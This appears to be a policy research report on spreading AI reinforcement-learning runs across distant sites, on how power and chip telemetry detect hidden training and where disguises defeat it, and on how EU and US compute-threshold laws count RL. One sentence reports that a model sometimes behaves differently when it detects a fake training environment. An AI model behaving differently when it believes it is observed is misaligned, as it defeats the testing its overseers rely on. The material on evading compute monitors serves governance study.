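|w| / 256

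The changes in RL are usually much smaller than this. Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, typically moves each weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in these experiments. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, so the trainer would have to push the weight in the same direction about 26 times before the workers' copy changed. Only weights smaller than about 0.0008 are likely to change in a single step, and most weights are larger. The trainer adds up the small changes in its precise copy and sends the new value once the rounded number changes, so they aren't lost.

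Miahi and Belilovsky measured this in five models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. On average about 99 percent of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step, and never less than 98 percent, even though nearly every weight had received some adjustment. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same in much larger models. For DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model, the unchanged share rose above 99.5 percent within a few steps. In a 30-billion-weight model, over 99 percent of the 32-bit weights changed in a typical step, but only 0.6 percent did in BF16 and 0.07 percent in an 8-bit format. Developers are moving to less precise formats to save memory and time, and this therefore also reduces the data they have to send.

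PULSE sends only the positions and new values of the weights that have changed, and the worker ends up with exactly the same rounded weights as if it had received a full copy. For a 7-billion-weight model this cuts each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. If the workers have to wait for it, the share of time they spend working is

utilisation = C / (C + S/B)

where C is the computing time between transfers, S is the size of the transfer and B is the bandwidth. (Utilisation here means time spent working, whatever rate of arithmetic the chips achieve.) With 50 seconds of computing between transfers, reaching 90 percent takes about 20 gigabits a second for the full weights but only 0.2 for the changes. A good office internet connection can manage 0.2 gigabits a second. Longer rounds lower the requirement further.

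Each changed weight must be sent with its position as well as its value, which reduces the saving. Hu and colleagues calculate that if a share ρ of the weights changes, the transfer shrinks by a factor of 1/(3ρ) before compression. With 0.62 percent of the weights changed, that factor is about 54, and compressing the positions and values raises it to about 100.

Developers can't use this trick to the same extent in pretraining, because learning rates are higher. Ruan and colleagues put typical rates at about 0.0001 in pretraining and about 0.000001 in RL. At the pretraining rate, any weight smaller than about 0.026 could change at each step, and that would include a large share of the weights. Developers have reason to keep the rate low in RL anyway, because training became unstable above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments.

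### Tests on slow and distant links

Several groups have since built systems to move weights between sites. *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also sends only the changes, through shared cloud storage. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that sends full weights but avoids sending them to the same site twice. The first worker group at a site to receive the new weights passes them on to the others over the site's fast local network.

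| System | Tested by | Largest model | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Jaghouar and colleagues | 32 billion weights | Internet, about 0.6 Gbit/s | Full weights delivered in 14 minutes |
| PULSE | Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 0.2 Gbit/s (calculated) | Workers busy 90% of the time; full weights would need 20 Gbit/s |
| SparseRL-Sync | Hu and colleagues | 106 billion | One cluster with its fastest network switched off, about 180 Gbit/s per server | Transfer time cut from 45.6 to 2.3 seconds |
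| AReaL-DTE | Peng and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 Gbit/s between clusters (partly calculated) | 71–80 seconds, against about 1,080 for full weights |
| AuroraRL | Ruan and colleagues | 14 billion | Internet between the US and Canada, 0.5–1 Gbit/s | 1–9% slower than a modelled single site |
| TensorHub | Ye and colleagues | 9 billion | Two data centres, 200 Gbit/s per server | Workers' waiting time cut by up to 19 times |

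AuroraRL is the most realistic test of ordinary internet links. For an 8-billion-weight model, it cut each transfer from 15.6 gigabytes to 202 megabytes, which took about three seconds to send. Ruan and colleagues then kept the trainer in the United States and spread the workers for a smaller model over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. The system processed 14 percent less text per second than with all the workers in Canada. When they sent full weights instead, the reduction was 83 percent. In a test of a cloud company taking back a rented machine mid-run, the other workers kept going and a replacement joined eight steps later.

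Ruan and colleagues estimated the single-site figure in AuroraRL's comparison by taking timings from their dispersed runs and replacing the internet transfer times with the time a fast local network would need. Even so, the gap is small. At the prices they collected, the dispersed system processed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens per dollar as a reserved cluster with a fast network, mainly because it could use cheaper chips rented by the hour. A developer could therefore have a good reason to spread out its rollout workers even if it had no interest in concealment.

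Peng and colleagues found that faster links help only up to a point. At 10 gigabits a second, synchronising the weights still took 70% to 100% as long as the rest of the training step, because finding the changes and installing them takes time at both ends. Unless the system synchronises in the background, the workers lose a lot of time however fast the connection is.

TensorHub's links were hundreds of times faster than AuroraRL's. When the older software sent full weights, each worker waited 7.8 seconds per step. TensorHub cut the time for each training step from 68 to 60 seconds. ByteDance uses the system in production, where Ye and colleagues say there are sometimes spare inference chips in a second data centre, although they tested that setup with only 24 chips.

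### Production runs

Cursor used dispersed RL to train a commercial product, Composer 2. It kept the trainer in one cluster and generated rollouts at several sites in the United States and Europe. Cassano recalled four clusters in total, very far apart. Cursor spread the work out because large single clusters are hard to find on the market. Dzhulgakov said a cluster twice the size of the one they had would have been much harder to get. When few people were using the previous model, Composer 1.5, Cursor also used some of the chips running it to generate rollouts for the new one.

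Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports that the full model takes up 1,024 gibibytes (about 1,100 gigabytes), while the changes from one version to the next averaged 20.3 gibibytes, or 2 percent as much. The trainer uploaded the changes to ordinary cloud storage. Each cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the new weights without a direct connection to the trainer. Total traffic over 50 steps fell by about 94 percent, rather than 98 percent, because the system also sent a full copy from time to time. A new version took a few minutes to reach all the clusters.

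By the utilisation formula, keeping the workers busy 90 percent of the time would require about 130 gigabits a second to send the full model, but only about 2.6 to send the changes. These figures assume that the trainer finishes a step every ten minutes and that the workers wait for each transfer. Cursor needed less bandwidth than this because most of the transfer took place in the background.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model it started from. Some of the gain came from continued pretraining, but it is still far larger than INTELLECT-2's. Fireworks AI sells the service it describes, and its account does not compare the run with the same run at a single site. Still, Composer 2 is a successful product, and Cursor trained it this way because it was practical. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor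 followed the same training recipe for Composer 2.5, whose additional training apparently used about as much computation as all of Llama 3's training. If Cursor also used the same arrangement of sites, dispersed RL has already been part of a very large training effort.

Other developers can now buy this as a service. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* describes generating rollouts on the same infrastructure that runs models for the company's commercial customers. The developer runs the trainer and uploads the changed weights. Baseten says that for GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model, the changes reach independent clusters around the world in under 40 seconds, and the clusters stop taking requests for only six seconds of that time.

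### What has to stay together

The trainer is the hardest part to spread across sites because its chips exchange gradients at every update, much as in pretraining. INTELLECT-2, AuroraRL and Composer 2 all kept the trainer in one place, and Cassano said that Cursor could not spread it around the world.

Miahi and Belilovsky have also made some progress on this by adapting DiLoCo, a method for pretraining over slow links. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the others the total change in its weights. The sites average these changes and continue from the same point. In their variant, PULSELoCo, each site sends only the changes large enough to survive rounding and saves the rest for the next exchange. For a 7-billion-weight model, this reduced what each site sent from 30.5 to 1.8 gigabytes, and the bandwidth needed for 90 percent utilisation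 from about 44 to 2.6 gigabits a second. Four models trained this way did as well on mathematics problems as with ordinary DiLoCo. Miahi and Belilovsky believe this was the first demonstration of DiLoCo-style RL on language models, so nobody yet knows how well it works for large ones.

DiLoCo makes it possible to spread out pretraining too. Jaghouar and colleagues say the method can cut communication by up to a hundredfold, but warn that communication becomes the bottleneck again as models grow. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was pretrained over the internet with about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a seventh of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 and less than 2 percent of the Llama 3 run. In November 2026, Core Automation described a run across two sites in its own write-up. But pretraining puts heavier demands on each site than generating rollouts does. Every site has to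 be a complete trainer, which stores the precise weights and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight. Together these take up at least six times as much memory as the rounded weights alone. The sites also have to combine their work at regular intervals, whereas a rollout worker can drop out at any time and the trainer loses only a few unfinished answers. RL therefore makes dispersal much easier, but only for generating text.

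Each rollout site still needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Composer 2 uses only 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights for any given token, but different tokens use different weights, so all of them must be in memory. At one byte each, the weights take up about 1,100 gigabytes. That would fill 14 H100s, not counting the working memory each answer needs, so a site would need at least two well-connected servers of eight chips each. Less precise number formats can reduce this, and Cursor uses a 4-bit format for part of the calculation. Even so, the smallest useful site for a model of this size is closer to a small server room than to the home computers that could take part in INTELLECT-2.

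Training on agent tasks also requires many ordinary computers. This was a minor problem for INTELLECT-2, because the workers could check a mathematical answer or test a short program themselves. Composer 2 learned by working in simulated copies of a programmer's computer. Cassano explained that these must be very realistic, because the model sometimes behaves differently when it detects a fake environment. Ruan and colleagues report that Cursor ran hundreds of thousands of these environments at a time, in four regions, because no single region could hold them all. The environments can therefore be in several places too, but someone has to run a large fleet of servers and connect it to the rollout workers.

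### How close are the tests to frontier scale?

Most of the published experiments are far smaller than a frontier RL run. AuroraRL used at most 18 chips, and TensorHub's test between data centres used 24. Hu and colleagues measured transfer times for a 106-billion-weight model on 128 chips, but in a single cluster, and they only projected the time for the 671-billion-weight model. Ye and colleagues used 1,024 chips, also in a single data centre, to test a trillion-weight model that they built by repeating the layers of a smaller one. Composer 2 is the main exception, but Cursor has only tens of thousands of chips, which Cassano contrasted with the millions at the biggest laboratories.

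Moving the weights is unlikely to prevent larger runs from spreading out. The share of weights left unchanged was highest in the largest model that Hu and colleagues measured, and a site needs only one copy of the changes however many workers it has. Staleness is harder to judge, because the two experiments that measured its effect used models with 1.5 and 4 billion weights and disagreed about whether a four-step delay does any harm. A loss too small to notice in those experiments could still matter to a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on RL.

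## What would monitors of large sites still see, and what would they miss?

Spreading RL rollout workers across more sites makes each site smaller without shrinking the overall job. RL usually gets less computation out of each chip than pretraining does, so the same amount of computation takes more chips and more electricity. A government monitoring from outside might therefore see more hardware than before but learn less about its purpose.

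### One run, four arrangements

Suppose a developer performs 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. The number of chips is the total divided by the number of operations one chip would complete in that time.

The run needs about 33,000 chips at 35 percent utilisation and about 116,000 at 10 percent. Under the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, the first case is an efficient pretraining run and the second is a fairly ordinary RL run.

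The power figures below assume 1.1 kilowatts per chip, which is the 850 watts at peak plus 250 watts of constant overhead used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Kimpson and colleagues chose these values for a simulation and did not measure them at an H100 site. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, all the figures would be over a third higher. Newer hardware would lower them somewhat, since Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply about 0.86 kilowatts of computing load per H100-equivalent.

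The last assumption is the trainer's share of the chips. In INTELLECT-2, generation took 4.5 times as much arithmetic as training, so the trainer did 18 percent of the total. A much larger run had nearly the same share when measured in chips rather than arithmetic. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of RL on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300s, with between 3.9 and 5.4 inference chips for every training chip, so the trainer had 16 to 20 percent of them.

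| Arrangement | Chips | Total power | Largest site | Each other site | Largest site at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at one site | 33,000 | 36 MW | 36 MW | None | 3.6 MW |
| RL at one site | 116,000 | 127 MW | 127 MW | None | 13 MW |
| RL spread evenly over 20 sites | 116,000 | 127 MW | 6.4 MW | 6.4 MW | 0.6 MW |
| RL with the trainer at one site and workers at 19 others | 116,000 | 127 MW | 23 MW | 5.5 MW | 2.3 MW |

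The even split is unrealistic for now, because nobody has shown that a large RL trainer can work across twenty sites. Keeping the trainer together is closer to what Cursor did. That arrangement uses three and a half times as much total power as pretraining, but its largest site is about a third smaller.

The second result depends on the trainer's share of the chips. The trainer's site is smaller than the pretraining site only if that share is below 29 percent, the ratio of the two utilisation figures (10/35). *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which presents a model that operates computers, describes RL on 512 H200 chips, half of them for training. With that split, the largest site in the example would draw 64 megawatts, nearly twice as much as the pretraining site.

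The gap in total size also depends on the assumed utilisation. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, which has 23.4 billion active weights, on 23.8 trillion tokens. This took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and ran on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. If a GB300 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, as the Colossus 2 figures suggest, utilisation was only around 12 percent. The RL stage still occupied 70 percent more chips than pretraining and used about twice as many chip-hours. At Colossus 2's average power per chip, pretraining would have drawn about 13 megawatts and RL about 23.

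Only one arrangement in the table, RL at a single site, would reach the 100 megawatts or so at which Epoch AI usually starts tracking a data centre, and the pretraining run would fall well short. Chips have improved enough that a developer with a hundred days no longer needs a giant site for a run of 10^26 FLOP, even without spreading it across sites. To find every such site, a monitor would have to search down to about 20 or 30 megawatts, and to about 5 megawatts to find the rollout workers too. At 10^25 FLOP, even the trainer would fit in a data centre of a size that many ordinary businesses use.

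Some of the capacity might already exist. A company that serves customers has to own enough chips for its busiest moments. *ROSE* replayed a day of real customer traffic on eight H800s and found that the chips' arithmetic units were busy only 18.9 percent of the time on average. The system uses this spare capacity for rollouts, and the serving chips may be in a different data centre from the trainer. In tests with up to 64 serving chips, it trained models 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as systems that used only their own chips. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes a similar overflow between clusters joined by a 20-gigabit link when one cluster has too few chips for the job. A monitor looking for construction would find nothing in either case, because the extra rollouts run in existing buildings.

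### What meters can tell about use

A large site may be used to serve customers, generate rollouts or write synthetic data, and these uses look alike in a satellite image. Several recent studies have tried to identify the workload from electricity or chip readings instead. Their methods are good at separating training from inference, but all three of these uses are inference, and telling them apart is a different problem.

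During training on many chips, power use drops by about 30 percent each time the chips exchange gradients, roughly once a second. Kimpson and colleagues wrote software that tracks these drops in the power supply of a whole data centre, even as their timing drifts. In simulations where one job dominated the site, the software detected training in at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings of it, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a large training run. Two meter readings a second are enough, provided each covers no more than half a second.

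Most attempts to disguise the rhythm failed. The most successful one escaped detection for a full day in 13 percent of simulated runs, but in small training experiments it needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. A passive meter that forces evaders to use that much extra computation would be valuable. However, all the power data came from a model of a data centre. The training half is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against real traces.

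It is hard to say whether this meter would detect RL training, because the study covers only synchronous training within a certain range of rhythms. An RL trainer synchronises its own chips, but it may pause to wait for rollouts. At a site that runs both the trainer and the rollouts, the trainer might account for only a fifth of the load. The software still detected training when the main run's share was that low, but the rest of the load was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, not rollouts. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that large batches of offline inference can have a cycle that resembles training. Synthetic data is often generated in such batches, so a site producing it could set off a false alarm.

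Measurements at the chip are more detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models excluded from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power during weight updates, which are limited by memory speed. They also tested four kinds of disguise, each of which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. For each disguise, they used a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth until they added a rule that looks for weight updates.

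Software can get similar accuracy without a probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at detecting whether a chip was training. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy was 43 to 87 percent. The operator's own software normally collects these readings, so the method works against a dishonest operator only if the hardware prevents tampering.

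Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the recordings in which no training took place. At one of the example's worker sites, with 5,000 chips running only inference, that rate would wrongly flag about 150 chips at any moment. A monitor would have to combine readings over time before sending anyone to investigate.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier first records the chip's supply current while it does the work the operator has declared, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. On one H200 running a very small model, with 168 million weights, the check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. Used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 periods of training inserted into declared inference,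 typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. These results depend on the first recording. If it leaves out some of the declared work, the monitor may raise constant alarms or miss the training altogether. An operator who trains during the recording can also prevent the monitor from detecting training later, with no visible sign of failure.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded ordinary inference and three kinds of fine-tuning, but no RL, and Kimpson's tests did not include RL either. Applied to an RL run, both methods would most likely classify the training chips as training and the rollout workers as inference. Those classifications would be correct, but about four fifths of the chips in Reflection AI's run would have been classified as inference. If the workers were at a separate site whose operator had declared that it was serving customers, Kimpson's check would probably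 find nothing wrong, because generating rollouts and serving customers involve the same operations.

Logs and network traffic offer better clues, such as repeated prompts and frequent new weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) adds another clue, the timing of requests. Customers' requests arrive unpredictably, sometimes in bursts, whereas an RL system decides when to send its own. A cloud company could look for these patterns. Synthetic data generation would be harder to detect because the model that writes the data need not receive new weights. Detection would also be harder when rollouts and customer requests share a chip, because their traffic is mixed.

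None of these experiments tested network measurements alone. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using network bandwidth together with power and chip activity. That figure comes from cooperative clouds, and accuracy falls when a developer divides training among several providers. Monitors outside a site currently have no tested way to tell whether it is mostly generating rollouts for reinforcement learning or serving customers.

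### Measuring a particular run

Knowing that some chips are training still doesn't establish how much computation went into one model. Electricity seems a promising measure, because every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how far it can go. They describe a chip's power as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations a second, r is the energy used per operation, and P₀ is overhead. The meter shows only P. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, so quite different amounts of computation can produce the same reading.

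The researchers calculated an upper limit on the undeclared computation that an energy record could fail to rule out, even with a perfect meter, as a fraction of what the chip could do at peak speed over the whole period. For Nvidia's A100, the limit was 1.16, so the record might not rule out a hidden workload as large as the chip's entire nominal capacity. The fraction can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. One schedule they tested hid computation equal to at least 0.41 of peak capacity. When the verifier had much more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

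Even the best of these results would leave a large uncertainty at a large site. The 116,000 chips in the RL example could perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if they ran at peak speed throughout. If the A100 result carried over to them, an uncertainty of 0.059 would be 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half the size of the run being measured. Power readings can show that a site is busy, but they are poor evidence that a run stayed below a limit.

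It is also unclear what a monitor should measure. Reflection AI changed the size of its trainer during the RL run, using five successive arrangements of chips and carrying over the training state each time. It also used RL to train a second specialist model for conversation and safety. It then merged the two specialists by training a third model, which wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities that the specialists assigned to each token. Someone watching the chips would see several jobs of different sizes, some mostly inference, although all of them contributed to the one model that Reflection AI released.

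Shared machines make the boundaries even harder to find. Colossus 2 has roughly ten times the capacity that the RL example needs. Its operator could do the same total computation by giving the run a tenth of the site for 100 days, or the whole site for eleven separate days over a year. Satellite images would show the same building throughout. On the first schedule, the run would be a small part of a site with several tenants. On the second, each burst would end within a day and the site would go back to its other work.

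The operator's records could connect these jobs, because each one starts from weights that an earlier one saved. Without those records, a monitor might identify every period of training and still not know which periods belonged to the same model.

### Will developers spread out?

Kryś and colleagues make the main case that training is becoming harder to detect. They distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Their main concern about detection is compute structuring, where a developer splits a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only an ordinary-looking job. Training methods that synchronise less often make this easier. Some reduce communication by a factor of up to 500, and INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model trained across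 continents, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Cloud companies might still be able to tell from the volume and destination of the traffic that the jobs belong together, but only if they share information with each other.

They add that RL is particularly well suited to dispersal, since it can easily involve a thousand forward passes for every backward pass. That ratio understates the trainer's share because it counts passes rather than arithmetic, and generation takes a separate pass for every token. If the trainer's share is nearly a fifth, as in INTELLECT-2 and Beam, a developer still has to put a substantial cluster somewhere.

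Ord likewise warns, in an essay for Forethought, that tracking the largest data centres will reveal less if developers rely more on inference after a model's release. Neither work accounts for the gigawatt sites of 2026. Those sites are the best evidence against this view, because companies would be unlikely to pay for them if they expected to manage without large sites.

A laboratory that pretrains its own models has good reasons to run RL at the same large site. It needs a big, tightly connected cluster in any case, and can use it for RL when no pretraining run is under way. Each additional site would also need its own copy of the model, power supply and repair staff. According to *ROSE*, companies with separate clusters for each job usually keep trainer and rollout workers together, joined by fast links, while the chips that serve customers may be elsewhere. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes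 a model that operates computers. The system that trains it sends weights only within a cluster, although the model practises on desktops that run on ordinary cloud machines outside it.

At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the RL run in the example would cost between $420 million and $830 million, so a 5 percent slowdown would add $20 million to $40 million. A company that already owns one suitable site would want a good reason to accept that extra cost.

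A company that has to rent chips has more reason to use scattered ones, which were cheaper for Ruan and colleagues and easier for Cursor to obtain. A shortage of electricity could lead even the richest companies to spread out their training. Kryś and colleagues expect such shortages to make distributed training more common, since it is hard to obtain gigawatts in one place. But a company short of power would probably link a few very large sites, which monitors can find, before it resorted to twenty small ones.

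Kryś and colleagues themselves expect the biggest cloud companies to stay ahead. Low-communication methods change where a developer can put its chips without reducing how many it needs, and a large company can adopt any method that a small one invents. For frontier developers, the stronger case is therefore that computing capacity remains largely detectable. Detecting capacity reveals little about how it is used, however. Epoch AI's data show where the chips are, but not how much of a laboratory's RL runs in each building. If most of it runs at the largest sites, monitors can see the buildings, but the RL is mixed in with everything else that happens there.

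### Laboratories, states and small groups

A leading laboratory can't realistically hide its computing capacity, and mostly doesn't try. It needs hundreds of thousands of chips to serve customers and run experiments, however much it uses RL. Monitors would lose track of what the chips are used for, because a new giant cluster no longer implies a new giant pretraining run. To follow the laboratory's progress, a government would need the laboratory's cooperation or a legal right to inspect it.

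A state that wanted to conceal a programme would have more options. It could accept the extra cost of dispersal, put rollout workers in existing military or commercial data centres, and build the trainer's site underground or inside another industrial plant, as Sastry and colleagues suggested a determined builder might. In the example, a foreign government would have to find one 23-megawatt site and distinguish it from other data centres of that size. It couldn't attach a meter without permission, so it could use the most accurate methods only under an agreement. If the state began with published weights and needed only 10^25 FLOP of RL, the trainer would draw about 2 megawatts, and finding it from imagery alone would depend largely on luck.

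Such a state would still need the chips. Dispersal makes them harder to obtain, since the RL example takes 116,000 H100s, while efficient pretraining takes 33,000. Importing them would leave a trail of purchases that registries and inspections could follow, but a country that makes its own chips, or already has a large stock for commercial use, would leave much less of a trail.

A small group could not afford either version of the 10^26 run, but it could afford something like the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. At Denain and Wu's prices, that would pay for between 360 and 720 H100s for 100 days, which would draw less than a megawatt. The group could rent them from several cloud companies without having a building of its own. Monitors of large sites could never have seen a project that small, with or without RL. They have more reason to worry about it now, because a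 few hundred chips that could once produce only a weak model can produce a capable one when training starts from a strong published base model.

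## Do laws that count training compute reach this work?

Detecting or measuring a training run has legal consequences only if the law counts the computation involved. The European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois impose duties on developers whose training exceeds a certain number of FLOP. All four laws cover at least some reinforcement learning (RL). They are less clear about whether they count the computation used to produce training data, and about who is responsible when one company pretrains a model and another improves it.

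In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the American reporting rule of 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, notes that experts disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only pretraining or also post-training and inference. The newer laws have settled part of that disagreement.

### What the European Union counts

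The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, counts the compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward the total.

The detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act. Their general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities.

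For synthetic data that isn't public, the developer must count the computation used to generate all the samples, including those it threw away. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. This raises the total substantially on hard problems, where most answers are wrong.

The counting rules don't name RL rollouts. But a rollout is privately generated text that a model trains on, so the same rule should cover it. The rule should also cover the answers that some RL methods discard because every answer in a group earned the same reward. Ord's report for GovAI also concludes that inference during training counts towards the EU threshold.

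The Commission lets developers leave out several other kinds of computation:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluating a model, or testing it for weaknesses
- research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, including failed attempts to generate data
- training a separate reward model to judge answers
- training the teacher model used in distillation.

The rules don't specifically address the compute used to run a reward model, which can be a substantial part of RL compute. The general rule suggests that it counts as training compute.

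A company that trains on answers from a rival's model can therefore leave out the compute used to pretrain that model. Read literally, the guidelines still require the company to count the compute used to generate the answers, unless the answers are public. But it doesn't know the size of the rival's model, so it could only guess. Because public data is exempt, a developer can also lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, without changing its model.

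A model's training compute total can keep growing after release, because the European Commission treats everything the developer does to the model after the large pretraining run as work on the same model. If OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base, as Kourabi and Patel believe, the RL for all of them would apparently count toward a single total.

Test-time compute after release doesn't count, since the recital covers only work done before deployment. But the EU can still reach a model that becomes dangerous through heavy inference. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

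### What three American states count

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't leave out RL on the grounds that it came after pretraining. Generating rollouts is part of RL as the term is ordinarily used, so it presumably counts too.

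New York and Illinois use the same counting rule. New York's appears in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its requirements for a published safety framework and annual independent audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard.

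None of the three mentions synthetic data, so what they cover depends on how a developer organises its work. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to each problem and a program picks out the correct ones. If the developer uses those to update the model straight away, this is RL and the computation counts. If the developer stores them and fine-tunes the model on them a month later, the chips do nearly the same work, but only the fine-tuning clearly counts.

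New York originally had a broader rule for distillation. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the distilled model's own computation cost more than $5 million, however few operations that took. The legislature dropped the distillation clause when it brought the law closer to California's.

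The strictest duties in all three states apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York previously defined its large developers by compute. Revenue is much easier to check than FLOP, but the compute threshold still applies, because a company has to train a frontier model before its revenue matters.

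The table summarises how the rules treat each kind of computation.

| Computation | EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| RL weight updates | Counted | Counted |
| RL rollouts | Counted under the general rule | Probably counted, as part of RL |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counted | Unclear |
| Public synthetic data | Not counted | Unclear |
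| Generating another company's answers for distillation | Counted if the answers are private | Unclear |
| Training that other company's model | Not counted | Probably not counted |
| Pretraining an inherited base model | Counted | Counted towards the model; unclear whether it counts towards the later developer |
| Test-time compute after release | Not counted | Not counted |

### One model, several totals

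Suppose a company starts from an open-weight model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. It uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for RL and another 4 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. If RL compute is split as in INTELLECT-2, about 0.5 × 10^24 goes into updating the weights and 2.5 × 10^24 into rollouts. Fine-tuning on the synthetic data would add little if the company kept only one answer in a hundred, so the totals below leave it out.

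| Computation included | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, RL and synthetic data | 12 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Pretraining and RL | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and RL weight updates | 5.5 × 10^24 | No |
| RL and synthetic data, without the inherited pretraining | 7 × 10^24 | No |

The Commission's rules give the first total, which is a fifth above the threshold. If the same company did the pretraining, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the company had published its synthetic data, the total would be 8 × 10^24 and the presumption wouldn't apply.

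If another company did the pretraining, the Commission first has to decide whether the second company has changed the model enough to become its "provider", the party legally responsible for it. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute, or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP here. The second company uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP, well above that, so it would count as the provider. The model's total compute would include the inherited pretraining, so the presumption of systemic risk should apply.

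However, for models that don't pose systemic risk, such as this base model, the guidelines count only computation that contributes *directly* to updating the weights. On a strict reading, generating rollouts and synthetic data doesn't, which leaves the second company with 0.5 × 10^24, well short of a third. The company might therefore have all the duties that come with systemic risk or none of them, depending on which definition of training compute applies to its modification. The Commission could still argue that the company is the provider, because the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or risks, and the one-third figure is only an indication of this.

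The American laws don't cover this model however its compute is counted, since 1.2 × 10^25 operations is about an eighth of their threshold. If every figure were ten times larger, the same problem would arise under those laws, because the model would be above the threshold with synthetic data counted (1.2 × 10^26 operations) and below it without (8 × 10^25).

The state laws also leave some doubt about whether a company that trains another company's model further counts as a frontier developer. California and New York include the original run in the model's total, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. In the larger example, the first company used 5 × 10^25 operations and the second used 7 × 10^25. The model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither company used that much itself.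 A court might attribute the whole total to the second company, because the counting rule covers changes to "a preceding foundation model". Illinois words its definition slightly differently but doesn't remove the doubt.

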